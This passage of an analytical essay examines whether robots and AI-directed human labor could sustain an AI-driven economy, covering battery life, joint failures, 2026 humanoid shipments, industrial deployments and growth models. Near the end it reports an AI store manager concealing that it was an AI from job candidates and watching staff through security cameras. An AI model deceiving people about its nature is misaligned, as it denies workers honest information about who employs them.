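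A better test would remove the bad interface. Brooks describes a device from Pulkit Agrawal's laboratory at MIT that nearly does this. A person puts a hand into a glove with a robot hand fixed about 10 centimeters away, and the robot's fingers copy the person's. The wearer can see the object directly and feels some of the force on the robot's joints. Researchers could time mechanics on a set of repairs, first with their own hands and then with the robot's. Wherever the mechanics failed with the device, a smarter AI would probably fail too. The laboratory built the device to collect training data, but it could be at least as useful for testing the robot hand.

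### Batteries, breakdowns and worn-out hands

Lee's second complaint about robot bodies concerns cost and endurance rather than dexterity. He contrasts a human body, which can work for decades, with a prototype that might cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two on a charge and need repairs after a few days. Viewers of a demonstration may not notice these problems because it lasts only minutes.

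Battery life depends heavily on the kind of body. Rivière and Denain put the best four-legged robots at about two hours and wheeled ones at 10 to 20 hours, although wheels struggle on slopes and rough ground. If a walking robot lasts two hours and then needs two hours to recharge, it can work only 12 hours a day. At a third of human speed, it would do the equivalent of four hours of human work. Swapping batteries would recover most of the charging time, but a person or machine would have to swap them.

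At 10 cents a kilowatt-hour, the electricity for a robot that drew 500 watts would cost only about 5 cents an hour, so the energy problem is mainly carrying enough of it. A factory arm can plug into the wall, and a robot on wheels can carry a heavy battery without having to balance it. The limit is worst for a robot that has to walk to a remote telephone pole, climb it and work there, which is the kind of job Lee thinks requires humanoids.

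Some robots already run for long periods. A DYNA Robotics robot folded napkins for 24 hours without human help, at about 60 percent of human speed and with 99.4 percent success. The company's robots also folded more than 200,000 towels for commercial customers over three months. But towels are light, clean and soft, so folding them puts little strain on a robot. A robot that pulled cable or loosened bolts all day would wear out much faster.

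Complex hands make the problem worse because they have more parts that can fail. If a robot has n joints that fail at random, each after an average of H hours of use, the robot needs a repair about every H/n hours. If each joint lasts an average of 20,000 hours, a two-armed machine with simple grippers and 16 joints would break down about every 1,250 hours, or two months at 20 hours a day. A humanoid with 40 joints would break down about every 500 hours, or less than a month. For the humanoid to average a year between repairs, each joint would have to last an average of 292,000 hours. These lifetimes are illustrative, and real joints wear out with age instead of failing at random, but each added finger joint is still another part that can fail.

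Brooks says that nobody has built jointed fingers that are strong, tough and long-lasting enough for industrial use. The usual robot hand is still two parallel fingers that open and close, a design from the mid-1960s, and one German company sells more than 1,000 varieties. Suction cups are the other common choice, and shippers have moved toward soft packages that the cups can grip more easily. Holson describes touch sensors as expensive and delicate, so adding them could make hands less durable.

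Better control can make up for some of this. The robotics company SkildAI has demonstrated software that adapts within moments when a motor jams or a limb breaks, letting the robot keep moving. An AI could also learn to put less strain on a weak joint, or notice a bearing wearing out and send the robot for repair before the bearing fails, but worn parts would still have to be replaced.

How much a breakdown matters depends on how much of people's time the repair takes. In Lee's example, a robot needs a new elbow motor every week. Suppose it works 140 hours a week at a quarter of human speed, so it does 35 hours of human work. If shipping, diagnosis and repair take 30 hours of people's time, the robot saves only 5 hours a week and is hardly worth having. If a technician can replace the motor on the spot in an hour, it saves 34. Robots that can be repaired this quickly could pass the growth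 test for quite a while despite frequent breakdowns.

A million of these robots would still need 25,000 full-time technicians. If the robots could swap the elbows themselves, at a quarter of human speed, the work would take only about 3 percent of their working time and the technicians wouldn't be needed. But factories would have to make a million elbow motors a week. Lee accepts that an AI could get by with fragile robots if it needed only a thousand, because it could keep repairing or replacing them. But he expects it to need tens of millions, and supplying spare parts for that many would require a whole industry.

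Lee also wonders whether machines made of steel and plastic can ever match a body that repairs itself. A torn rubber fingertip can't heal as a cut finger does, so it has to be replaced. He compares this with flight, where airplanes outdo birds in many ways but engineers are nowhere close to building a machine that flies as efficiently as a bird and can land on a branch. The comparison may better support the opposing view, since airplanes are very useful without being able to land on branches. Similarly, a robot doesn't have to heal if another robot can fit a new finger and there are always replacements available.

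## What humanoids and other robots do at work in 2026

Lee treats the number of humanoids as the main sign to watch, and that number is rising fast. The research firm Counterpoint counted more than 38,000 shipped in the first nine months of 2026, over 16,000 of them in the third quarter, according to DIGITIMES's *全球人形機器人3Q26出貨量突破1.6萬台 中國雙雄穩居市佔領頭羊* (2026). For all of 2025, Counterpoint counted 16,000 installed (*Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025*).

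Other analysts get different totals. For the first half of 2026, Counterpoint counted just over 22,000 humanoids. Smart Analytics Global counted about 19,100, according to TechNode's *Chinese Makers Accounted for More Than 97% of Global Humanoid Robot Shipments* (2026), and the research firm IDC counted nearly 25,000, according to Gasgoo's *IDC* (2026). A Chinese industry committee counted more than 40,000 from China alone, according to Tao and Zhang's *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* (2026). The committee's half-year figure for China is higher than Counterpoint's nine-month figure for the world, so the two are probably counting different things, possibly because people disagree about what a humanoid is. Counterpoint, for example, includes some wheeled machines with two arms and a torso.

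### What buyers use humanoids for

Most of these robots do not make, move or repair anything. Counterpoint Research (2026) estimates that more than 60 percent of first-half shipments went to entertainment, performance, research and data production. About 19 percent went to service and guidance, which includes shops, 13 percent to manufacturing, and 5 percent to warehousing and logistics.

Out of 22,000 robots, that comes to about 2,900 for factories and 1,100 for warehouses. Even if each of these 4,000 robots worked two shifts a day at human speed, they would replace about 8,000 workers, whereas Cotra guesses that tens of millions of people sustain today's AI systems.

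Data production is a strange category to count as demand, because it usually means people teleoperating robots to record training data. A company that buys a humanoid for this is investing in better future robots, and in the meantime the robot adds to human work.

Smart Analytics classifies over 70 percent of robot shipments as "industrial and commercial," TechNode reports, but that category could include robots that greet shoppers as well as those that load machines.

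Published summaries of the third quarter give no new percentages, but growth came mostly from parks, shops and other public places, according to 东方财富网's *机构：今年Q3全球人形机器人出货突破1.6万台* (2026). Ethan Qi, an associate director at Counterpoint, says humanoids are also entering factories, warehouses and logistics, but mainly in experimental projects, as Infox.ru's *Мировые поставки гуманоидных роботов превысили 38 000 экземпляров* (2026) reports. UBTECH, a Chinese company with many customers in car and electronics manufacturing, saw its share of shipments rise from about 4 percent in the first half to nearly 20 percent in the third quarter. This is weak evidence of factory use, because Infox.ru attributes the company's growing sales to a new series of lifelike robots that interact with visitors.

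Some of the service jobs are now routine. More than 300 robots from AgiBot, the largest maker by shipments, have performed and given educational tours at a Chimelong theme park in southern China since September. AgiBot has also placed 100 robots as shopping guides in ASDA stores, where they work more than ten hours a day, according to Gasgoo. Robots from another Chinese company, Galbot, work in pharmacies run with the delivery company Meituan. Infox.ru says that project has moved from a pilot to regular operation.

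These jobs show that humanoids can operate every day among the public, but they have little bearing on the growth test because Binder's self-building economy does not need tour guides. Pharmacy work is a partial exception, since finding the right box on a shelf is much like picking an order in a warehouse.

The shift toward industry has been slow. According to IDC (2026), more than 85 percent of 2025 deployments were in performances, education, data collection and guided tours. Counterpoint's closest categories made up about 80 percent in the first half of 2026, although the two firms may classify robots differently. In an earlier forecast, Counterpoint expected logistics, manufacturing and the car industry to account for 72 percent of installations in 2027. Manufacturing and logistics would have to quadruple their combined 18 percent share to reach that level.

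### Humanoids in factories and warehouses

Announcements about industrial humanoids often mix robots already at work with robots a company hopes to buy. In the table, "plan" means no customer is using the robot for the job yet, "pilot" means a customer is testing it, and "routine" means it is part of normal operations. The last two rows are for comparison.

| Robot and job | Body | Status | Results so far |
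|---|---|---|---|
| Apptronik's Apollo, warehouse work for GXO | Humanoid with legs | Plan for up to 1,000 | Trials begin in 2027 |
| Tesla's Optimus, industrial work | Humanoid with legs | Plan | Customer shipments due in 2027 |
| Figure 03, sorting packages | Humanoid with legs | Company demonstration | Almost as fast as a person |
| Figure 03, sorting car parts at BMW | Humanoid with legs | Pilot | Still in field tests in August |
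| CATL's robots, plugging in battery connectors | Humanoid, legs or wheels unspecified | Routine | Human speed and 99% reliability, according to CATL |
| AgiBot's G2, testing tablets at Longcheer | Humanlike upper body on wheels | Routine | Keeps up with the production line |
| Agility's Digit, moving totes for GXO | Humanoid with legs | Routine | More than 100,000 totes |
| Amazon's Vulcan, picking and stowing items | Fixed arm | Routine | Close to human speed |
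| Boston Dynamics' Stretch, unloading boxes | Arm on a mobile base | Routine | Apparently faster than people |

The most impressive factory result comes from CATL, a Chinese battery maker whose robots plug connectors into battery packs. The connectors hang from flexible cables that twist and sag. Rivière and Denain call such cables notoriously difficult for robots, and stiff cables are among the things Binder is least sure a robot could manage.

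A 99 percent success rate still leaves some work for a person. If a battery pack had ten connectors, about one pack in ten would have at least one failure. A failure would matter little if the robot noticed and tried again, but it would be a serious problem if a loose connector left the factory inside a battery. CATL's figure does not distinguish between failures the robot corrects and those it misses.

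AgiBot's G2 robot works at a Longcheer tablet factory in Nanchang. According to Gasgoo, it covers the whole quality inspection line, including tests of the tablets' sound and radio emissions, and keeps up with the factory's pace. Testing suits a robot because the test equipment does the measuring, the tablets are rigid and all the same shape, and the job takes less dexterity than plugging in a cable.

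The G2 and Galbot's S1 are both mobile manipulators, with wheels and a roughly human upper body. The S1 has two arms and is designed for heavy loads, and Galbot announced it had successfully tested the robot on CATL's production lines in March. Analysts who count these robots as humanoids make factories appear to have more use for walking robots than they do.

### Figure's package sorting

Figure's robots pick up packages at a conveyor belt, turn them so that a scanner can read the barcode, and pass them on. Rivière and Denain reviewed a one-hour video of this work in February and found the robot about four times slower than an average worker. It handled more than 95 percent of the packages correctly.

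That speed is already out of date. In May, Figure 03 robots sorted 250,000 packages in 200 hours, according to Asia Business Daily's *Three Shifts of Eight Hours, No Food or Sleep for 200 Hours*. That is 1,250 packages an hour, or one every 2.9 seconds. Figure also held a ten-hour contest between a robot and an intern named Aime, who sorted 12,924 packages to the robot's 12,732, a difference of 1.5 percent (ProPakistani, 2026).

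Aime took meal and rest breaks. If they totaled an hour, he handled a package every 2.5 seconds while working, compared with the robot's 2.83. But he finished with blisters and a very sore forearm, and he could not have done the same again overnight.

Four robots took turns during the long run, according to TechRepublic's *Figure Humanoid Robots Sort Packages Non-Stop in 24/7 Demo*. The hourly rate is about what a single robot managed in the contest, so one robot seems to have worked while the others charged or waited. Staffing one position around the clock takes just over four people working 40-hour weeks, so on these numbers the four humanoids did the work of about four employees, even though each robot was on duty only about a quarter of the time. If they had run on wall power, one or two robots might have been enough.

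Reliability is harder to judge. Brett Adcock, Figure's chief executive, said the robots had sorted their first 30,000 packages with "zero failures". Humanoid.guide's *Figure AI humanoids demonstrate 24-hour sorting in livestream* reports that an outside roboticist noticed misplaced barcodes and a dropped package, and pointed out that the task was only one small part of a warehouse job. Adcock may have meant that no robot broke down or needed help. A warehouse operator would also care about packages sorted with the barcode facing the wrong way, because somebody has to find them.

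The run took place at Figure's headquarters. It is good evidence that the robots can keep working for days, but Figure chose the packages and the conveyor. Even so, its robots have nearly caught up with the slowest specialized parcel robots in Edwards's comparison.

### Pilots, paid work and plans

BMW is testing the same model on a real job. At its Spartanburg plant, Figure 03 robots sort incoming parts and place them in carts in the order the assembly line needs them (Сергеев, 2026, *На заводе BMW трудоустроили человекоподобных роботов*). Automated wheeled vehicles then haul the carts to the line, though a humanoid could presumably push a cart itself. This is close to the mix of robot bodies Binder has in mind.

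The Star's *Robots that walk and talk are coming to car factories* (2026) reported in August that BMW's humanoids were still in field tests. It also cited experts who warned that humanoids may not bring the efficiency gains their supporters promise.

Digit, a walking robot from Agility Robotics, has a longer record of paid work. It has moved more than 100,000 totes, or plastic warehouse bins, for the logistics company GXO. That count deserves some caution because it comes from New Market Pitch's *Humanoid Robotics Leaderboard Tracker (2026)* (2026), a page by a company that sells market research. Figure's robots passed 100,000 packages in about 80 hours. The comparison is unfair to Digit, which has to carry its loads from one place to another, but it gives a sense of how small Digit's total is for a large warehouse company.

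GXO and Apptronik plan to deploy up to 1,000 humanoid robots over four years, starting in North America in late 2027, if trials go well (*GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots*, Robotics & Automation News, 2026). From 2027, they will try Apptronik's Apollo on picking, packing, sorting and moving cases and totes, and judge each use against agreed targets for productivity and safety. The companies have worked together since 2024 but still have to establish which jobs Apollo can do well enough.

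Tesla has bigger ambitions but is further from putting its robots to paid work. Elon Musk told investors in October that Tesla had begun "early production" of its Optimus humanoid in Fremont, California, and planned to ship to customers in 2027 (Owens, 2026, *Tesla begins humanoid production in California*). The first customers would use it for industrial work. Tesla designed the production line for a million robots a year, but that capacity doesn't show how useful each robot will be. In 2025, Tesla and Figure each shipped a few hundred humanoids at most, while AgiBot and Unitree each shipped more than 5,000, according to figures from the research firm Omdia in Fortune (2026).

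### The robots already doing most of the work

Amazon alone has more than a million robots, far more than the number of humanoids in the world. Most are mobile machines that move goods around warehouses and have limited autonomy. If GXO eventually deployed all 1,000 Apollos, they would equal about 0.1 percent of Amazon's fleet.

Factories also have millions of industrial arms. Counterpoint's totals for 2025 and the first nine months of 2026 add up to about 54,000 humanoids, so even two million arms would outnumber them 37 to one. Rivière and Denain leave most of these arms out of their ratings because the arms follow scripts and do not perceive their surroundings or make decisions.

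Amazon's Vulcan does both, and its job is much harder than a welding arm's. It takes items from storage pods and stows them in compartments, adjusting its grip to handle a book, a bottle or a bag of candy. It handles each item at close to human speed, and over a long period it handles more items than a person because it takes no breaks. When it cannot handle something, it calls for a person. But Vulcan can barely move from its spot, and Amazon has to keep people out of the area around it.

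Boston Dynamics' Stretch unloads heavy cardboard boxes from shipping containers and puts them on a conveyor. It works in warehouses for the clothing company Gap and appears to be faster than a person. Rivière and Denain estimate that it costs between $300,000 and $500,000, many times the price of a small humanoid, so customers are willing to pay for a machine that does one job well. Stretch is autonomous only while it unloads, and an employee has to bring it to each container.

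Roboticists interviewed by Rivière and Denain estimated that warehouse robots like these are more than 99 percent reliable, and possibly 99.9 percent. A robot that is 99 percent reliable needs help with ten of every 1,000 items, compared with one at 99.9 percent, so one person could look after ten times as many of the more reliable robots.

Flexible robots sometimes replace more specialized equipment. Staples Canada gained flexibility without humanoids when it replaced the conveyors in its largest fulfillment center, which handles nearly half of its online orders, with mobile robots. Unlike a conveyor, which moves goods along one route, these robots can take a new route whenever the layout changes.

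This fits Rivière and Denain's overall judgment that in industrial work the humanoid form is "rarely the best suited for the job". They ignored the robot's shape when grading, so they had no reason to favor one kind of body. They note that some warehouses and factories can arrange their surroundings to suit the robot, which weakens the drop-in argument there. They add that a purpose-built machine will outperform a robot that can do only the task it trained on.

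### How much would change with better AI

Specialized machines are well ahead of humanoids in 2026, as one would expect while robots remain hard to control and slow to learn new jobs. A buyer who chooses Stretch over a humanoid is therefore judging the software as well as the body, and might choose differently if an excellent AI controlled both robots.

Comparisons of robots' speed with human workers' can change quickly. Between two public demonstrations, Figure's robots went from about a quarter of a worker's speed to nearly matching it, although some of the improvement may have come from better hardware.

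However, better AI would also help the other machines. Vulcan would need to call for a person less often. Stretch could find its own way to the next container, a kind of navigation that warehouse robots already handle well. If AI improved every robot equally, the humanoid would still have legs that it hardly needs at a conveyor.

The wheels on Chinese factory robots are some evidence that this disadvantage would last. For industrial work, AgiBot and Galbot put humanlike arms on a wheeled base. Wheels are simpler to control, which might matter less with better software, but no improvement in AI would remove their advantage in carrying heavy batteries and loads.

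The sales figures are much weaker evidence about small and irregular jobs. Companies tend to automate their most repetitive operations first, and specialized machines do best at those jobs. Binder considers repair the natural work for a somewhat-humanoid body, but none of the industrial robots in the table does repairs. The absence of such a body from the market could therefore mean that it is wrong for repair, or only that nobody can control it well enough yet.

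Rivière and Denain describe two views of what more capable robots would add to manufacturing. One is that factories already use specialized machines for repetitive work and people for work that requires thinking, so few jobs remain where better dexterity would make much difference. The other is that cheaper and more general robots would bring automation to small operations that cannot justify a custom production line. The second view matters more for the many small suppliers that AI depends on, and Amazon's success at an enormous scale is hardly evidence against it.

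GXO's trials should give a fairer comparison than most, because Apollo will have to work alongside the company's existing automation and meet the same kind of targets. The most informative result would be how long Apollo takes to switch between jobs. If it can pack boxes in the morning and move totes in the afternoon with little help from engineers, it could be worth buying even if specialized machines do each job better.

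## The tasks left to people, and AI directing human workers

If specialized machines keep their lead, they may do 95 to 99 percent of physical work, as Lee expects, with people doing the rest. That economy might manage without humanoids, depending on how much the remaining work would slow the rest of the economy and how much AI could raise the output of the people doing it.

### Room to grow

Binder points out that if people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it needed more workers, because the people freed from the other 19 tasks could all switch to the remaining one.

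To see why, suppose each unit of output takes a hours of labor and the workforce supplies L hours a year, so it can make at most L/a units. Machines then take over all but a share s of those hours. Each unit now needs only sa hours of human work, and the most the same workforce can support is

$$Y_{\max} = \frac{L}{sa} = \frac{1}{s}\cdot\frac{L}{a}$$

Output can reach 20 times its old level when 5 percent of the work is left to people, and 100 times when 1 percent is left, as in the earlier example of the cable-fitters.

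An economy that doubled every year would use up this room quickly, growing 20-fold in 4.3 years and a hundredfold in 6.6. Binder expects that people will probably have worked out how to automate the last tasks by then. Automating only some of them would still raise the limit, which doubles each time the share left to people halves.

The share has to be measured in hours rather than tasks, because if one task in 20 took up 15 percent of the hours, output could grow less than sevenfold.

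The formula also assumes that every worker can do the remaining work. If only a fraction f of the workforce can, the limit falls to f/s. For example, if the last 5 percent consists of climbing poles and squeezing through crawl spaces, and only a quarter of workers are fit enough, output could grow fivefold instead of 20-fold. Any new work the machines create for people, such as replacing worn-out elbow motors, also counts toward s.

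### When the remaining work is scattered

In a conversation with Cotra, Lee objected that the remaining work is scattered across mines, telephone poles and crawl spaces. Workers freed from a factory in Ohio can't work at a mine in Chile unless they move there.

Ten thousand remote sites with 50 employees each would employ 500,000 people. If machines took over 99 percent of the hours, the remaining work would average half a job per site, or 5,000 jobs in total. But if faults can't wait, each site needs someone present at all hours. That takes about five employees per site, or 50,000 in total, once holidays and sick days are included.

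| Staffing at each site | People per site | People in total | Growth in number of sites that 500,000 people could staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average hours only | 0.5 | 5,000 | 100-fold |
| One person on the day shift | 1 | 10,000 | 50-fold |
| One person at all hours | 5 | 50,000 | 10-fold |
| Three different trades at all hours | 15 | 150,000 | 3.3-fold |

Round-the-clock cover takes ten times as many people as the average workload requires, or 30 times as many if a fault might need an electrician, a mechanic or a welder.

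Growth would be less limited than the last column implies, because most of these people would be waiting for something to go wrong. A mine needs five employees to keep one person on duty at all hours, but they spend only about a tenth of their time working, so the mine could produce roughly ten times as much before it needed a sixth. The economy could therefore grow at most tenfold by opening more mines of the same size, but closer to a hundredfold if it could also enlarge them.

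Telephone poles can't be made ten times bigger, though. For work on poles and in crawl spaces, travel takes the most time. A one-hour job with three hours of driving takes four hours of a worker's time, which would cut a hundredfold limit to 25-fold.

Scattered work therefore lowers the limit on expansion a lot but still leaves room for a large one. It is a bigger problem for Cotra's suggestion that a few thousand people might be enough to support millions of robots. That could work only if the remaining tasks were concentrated in a few places or could wait for a visiting crew.

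A humanoid could also be worth the most at these sites. Five workers at $30 an hour cost $300,000 a year and spend most of their time waiting. A $30,000 humanoid, the price Binder assumes, would be a bargain even if it worked slowly and stood idle nine-tenths of the time. But it would have to handle nearly everything that went wrong, because a site that still needs one person on call at all hours saves nothing.

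### Why rare tasks matter more for self-sufficiency

As with the cable-fitters, a job that takes too few hours to limit growth could still stop the machines if no people were left to do it. Cutting the human share from 5 percent to 0.1 percent would multiply the room for growth by 50, but the machines would still fail the self-sufficiency test if any of the remaining work was essential. Companies also have little reason to automate that last fraction, because they save the most by automating the tasks that take the most hours.

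The machines might avoid some of the remaining tasks or get by doing them badly. A task would stop them only if they could not do it, avoid it or put it off forever.

### An economic model of scarce hands

Economists have a version of the same problem, in which a few tasks hold back an economy that is otherwise automated. In a 2025 working paper, the economist Pascual Restrepo models AGI as a technology that can do any human task if it has enough computing power. The amount of a task that gets done is

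$$X = L + \frac{Q}{\alpha}$$

where L is the human labor spent on it, Q is the computing spent on it, and α is the computing needed to replace one unit of human labor. As computing grows, machines take over every task that would otherwise limit growth, and the share of income that goes to workers approaches zero.

Bara (2025), in *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*, splits the tasks into cognitive and physical ones. The paradox in the title is that seeing, moving and handling things, which people find easy, can take far more computing than mathematics or logic. Bara therefore makes α much larger for physical tasks, and infinite for a few that the economy can't do without. One version of the model combines cognitive work and physical work like this:

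$$Y = A\,X_c^{\,1-\beta}\,X_p^{\,\beta}$$

Here A is general productivity and β measures how much physical work matters. If physical work stays limited by human labor while computing grows without limit, workers' share of income settles at β instead of falling to zero.

Output has no ceiling in this model, because more thinking can always make up for a shortage of physical labor, although less and less efficiently. If β is one-half and the supply of physical labor is fixed, increasing output 20-fold takes 400 times as much cognitive work. The 1/s arithmetic assumes that each unit of output needs a fixed amount of human labor that thinking can't replace. That assumption is more realistic in the short run, since someone still has to connect the cables however good the planning is. Over several years, engineers could design products with fewer cables, which makes Bara's model more plausible.

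Bara also gives an example with a timeline, which assumes that replacing an hour of human work takes 10¹⁴ computer operations if the work is cognitive and 10²¹ if it is physical. In the example, the world's AI computing starts at 10²² operations a year and grows by about 22 percent a year, and the labor supply is a billion hours a year, or about 500,000 full-time workers. Machines take over all the cognitive work after 11.5 years, when computing reaches 10²³ operations a year. They take over the physical work after 92 years, when it reaches 10³⁰.

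These dates deserve no weight because Bara derives the starting figure from an estimate of world computing capacity in FLOPS, which normally means operations per second, but treats it as a yearly total. An H100 chip performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, so the Abilene campus alone could do what Bara counts as a year of the world's computing in about ten seconds. If the estimate is read as a per-second figure, machines could do all the cognitive work from the start and all the physical work within six years. But that calculation assumes 500,000 workers, which is far too few. With a billion workers, automating physical work would take about 44 years.

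The example also assumes a ten-million-fold gap between the two kinds of work, the largest allowed by the ranges Bara cites for reasoning and for controlling a robot. With the smallest, a hundredfold gap, physical automation would follow cognitive automation by 23 years instead of 81.

The model also omits robots, though it includes computing. If worn-out fingers or missing touch sensors are what hold robots back, more computing may not help. The model can represent this only by making α very large or infinite, which assumes the conclusion. It is more useful for showing that a scarce kind of human labor can stay valuable while everything around it becomes cheap. Bara suggests investing in tools, exoskeletons and other ways to make people more productive at physical work. AI could also make people more productive by telling them what to do.

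### The tenfold estimate

Forethought expects AI-directed human labor to be the first stage of an industrial explosion, because it needs better AI but no better robots. Workers could wear phones with cameras and microphones while an AI watched and advised each of them. The AI could also improve whole factories and coordinate many people on a large project. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that output could rise about tenfold. They multiply a factor of 2 for more productive workers, 3 for better-run organizations and 2 for an increase in the number of manual workers, then round 12 down to 10.

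The first factor is based partly on wages, which range from $13 to $26 an hour for American laborers, and partly on studies in which the best workers in a firm produce 1.5 to 2 times as much as the average. A worker who produces twice the average is three standard deviations above the mean, or about one in 700. An AI could pass on much of what an outstanding roofer knows, but not the roofer's physical abilities, so doubling the output of a whole workforce this way seems optimistic.

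Workplace experience with live guidance isn't very encouraging so far. Industrial augmented reality, which displays instructions over a worker's view of a machine, has a history of pilots that didn't lead to wider use. In *Why Industrial Augmented Reality Pilots Failed To Scale*, Alagusundaram (2026) blames the headsets less than the systems behind them, which need to recognize equipment, draw on its live data and work across a fleet of machines. Better AI should help at least with recognition. Amazon's delivery drivers are now getting AI glasses, according to Tom's Guide's *Amazon drivers are getting AI glasses*, which may soon provide evidence from a much larger workforce.

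AI instructions could help workers most with unfamiliar jobs. In the example of the remote sites, one person with an earpiece might do the work of all three trades. That would cut the number of people needed from 150,000 to 50,000 without anyone working faster, though the AI still couldn't move workers from one mine to the next.

The largest factor is 3, for better-run organizations. It is based on the finding that top firms are about three times as productive as the average. Some of that advantage comes from better machinery, which advice can't provide. Davidson and Hadshar partly allow for this by using a less extreme comparison than they do for workers. But top firms probably also employ better workers, and the first factor already includes that advantage.

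### What happens when AI runs a shop

The most direct evidence on whether AI is a good manager comes from Andon Labs, a San Francisco startup that tests AI agents by giving them real businesses to run. The company began with a vending operation in Anthropic's office. In an early account, Anthropic saw clear ways to improve on most of the AI's failures. A year later, Andon's co-founder Lukas Petersson said he didn't think people could do much better (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*).

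Shops and cafés have been harder for AI agents to run. Andon gave an agent called Luna $100,000 and a three-year lease and told it to open a store in San Francisco and make a profit. SFist (2026) reported that Luna chose the stock, set the prices and hired the staff, but failed to schedule anyone for opening day. By August the store had not made a profit.

A second agent, Mona, runs a café in Stockholm. By early May, the café had sold more than $5,700 of food and drink in about three weeks, but less than $5,000 of its original budget remained, according to Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona* (2026). Many new cafés with human managers also lose money, so Mona's purchases may be better evidence of its management than the café's accounts are. Willison (2026), in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, quotes Andon's report that Mona ordered 120 eggs for the café, which has no stove. When the staff objected,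 Mona suggested using the high-speed oven, and they pointed out that the eggs would probably explode.

At present, putting an AI in charge of a small shop doesn't seem to triple its productivity, and may well lower it. The vending business suggests this can change within a year when the work is simple, and Petersson says the simplest operations go best. Running a factory is harder than running a café, but an AI able to do all remote work would be a much better manager than Luna.

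### Moving desk workers to manual jobs

The last factor of 2 assumes that many people whose desk jobs have disappeared would take up manual work. It comes from applying the 1/s rule to an economy in which AI does all the remote work and none of the physical work. Binder classified 47 percent of labor as needing a body of some kind. If everyone did that work full-time, the amount of it would grow by a factor of 1/0.47, or about 2.1.

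This agrees well with Davidson and Hadshar's figure, but it requires everyone to switch, including people who are too old, unwell or unwilling. The tenfold estimate also can't simply be multiplied by 1/s, because both calculations count the same people switching. Without the last factor, AI direction would raise the limit set by the remaining tasks at most about sixfold.

If each of the three factors were 1.5, their product would be 3.4 instead of 12. Even with more workers and better instructions, machinery, materials and power would also run short long before output rose tenfold. An estimate of a few times current output seems easier to defend.

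Even the full tenfold gain would happen only once. After those 3.3 doublings, further growth in an economy that depended on human labor would require more people. Forethought expects demand for physical labor to drive robot development at that point. AI-directed labor could therefore delay the need for humanoids or pay for their development, but it could never pass the self-sufficiency test.

### AI agents that hire people

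RentAHuman, a website that opened in February 2026, lets AI agents hire people for jobs that need a body. Its page *Hire humans for any task* advertises more than 787,000 profiles of people available for work.

Agents have posted far fewer jobs. *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (YeckehZaare, 2026) examined 779 tasks found by searching the site and a small competitor on May 31. The sites' labels attributed 676 of them to humans and 72 to agents or bots. Of those 72, 54 called for action in the physical world. They came from 20 displayed names, and nobody had verified the labels. The search also missed some listings, but it would have had to miss a great many to change this conclusion.

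*Hire a human* (Pérez Colomé, 2026) reports that an artist, Peter Weiler, tried out the site RentAHuman by paying someone $70 to stand in a Budapest square for two hours. The person held a sign that read "An AI hired me for this job," although Weiler had placed the order. RentAHuman's founder says that most listings come from people who run or use agents, and that the jobs are basic because the company is focusing on tasks anyone can do.

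An agent that hires a stranger also has to check whether the job was done. More than half of the agent-labeled listings included a request for photographs as proof, compared with about a third of the human-labeled ones. Of all 779 listings, 31 percent included a request for proof of identity. A camera worn throughout the job would let the agent verify more, but it would also expose much more of the worker's life.

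Andon's agents have gone further as employers. Euronews (2026) reports that Mona applied for the café's permits, advertised on Indeed and LinkedIn, and interviewed baristas by phone. But this is ordinary management, which is very different from telling workers what to do with their hands. The baristas already know how to make coffee, and they gave the instructions about the eggs.

### Whether people would agree to it

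Lee thinks an AI could run a whole society through people wearing cameras and earpieces a decade or more before robots could replace them. But he doesn't think people would put up with it, and he hopes they wouldn't.

They would also need to know whom they were working for. Luna chose not to tell job candidates that it was an AI when it judged that telling them would hurt its chances of hiring them, according to daily.dev's *We gave an AI a 3 year retail lease in SF*. It also monitors its staff through the store's security cameras, Tom Ryan reports for RetailWire. Research that YeckehZaare cites found that gig workers who were monitored more by software trusted the software less and worried more about their privacy.

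For now, people oversee these agents and bear legal responsibility for the workers. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) describes an employee who was late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna, the store's AI manager, had written an attendance policy months earlier and then lost track of it. It recommended dismissal only after Andon told it to search its memory for the policy and reconsider whether the employee was a good fit. Andon staff then reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. Andon legally employs everyone at the store and guarantees their pay.

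The Stockholm café has passed an inspection by Sweden's labor authorities, Lichtenberg reports. That is encouraging for AI managers working under a human employer, but we can infer little from it about agents that hire strangers directly. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) lists informed consent, wages, jurisdiction and liability among the unresolved problems. If an agent running in one country tells someone in another to climb a pole and the person falls, it may be hard to establish who owes compensation.

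Rules on these matters could slow the rollout considerably, and Forethought accepts that the pace would depend on regulation and on how readily people adapt. High wages might overcome some of people's reluctance, since workers willing to do the remaining physical work would be in great demand.

Workers who are free to refuse tasks could also protect against an AI with dangerous aims, but only if they could tell what the tasks were for. Another RentAHuman listing offered €9 for walking slowly in circles outside Porto's city hall for ten minutes and filming it. Someone took the job even though the listing gave no reason for it.

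## How fast enough robots could be built

An AI that could control any robot perfectly would still need people until factories had built enough robots. It could direct human workers in the meantime, for a period that depends on how quickly robot production can grow. Humanoids might take longer to supply than other robots, because production starts from small numbers and each humanoid has many joints.

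Denain and Rivière's *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Epoch AI, 2026) estimates how many robots were made in 2025 and how fast production had been growing.

| Type of robot | Made in 2025 | Doubling time of yearly output, 2022–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | about 8 years |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years |
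| Wheeled robots | 33 million | 3.5 years |

Most of the wheeled robots are vacuum cleaners, so that total is a poor guide to robots for mines or factories. Robot arms are a better comparison. The arms produced in 2025 would have been enough for 285,000 two-armed mobile manipulators, about 18 times the number of humanoids.

If humanoid output kept doubling every six months, it would reach about 75 million a year in 2031. Denain and Rivière put little trust in this projection, since a very small number is easy to double and most buyers so far want humanoids for research or marketing. But shipments in 2026 are still close to the trend. If the last quarter only matches the third, Counterpoint's total for the year will be about 54,000, which implies a doubling time of about seven months.

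### What a sudden surge in demand could do

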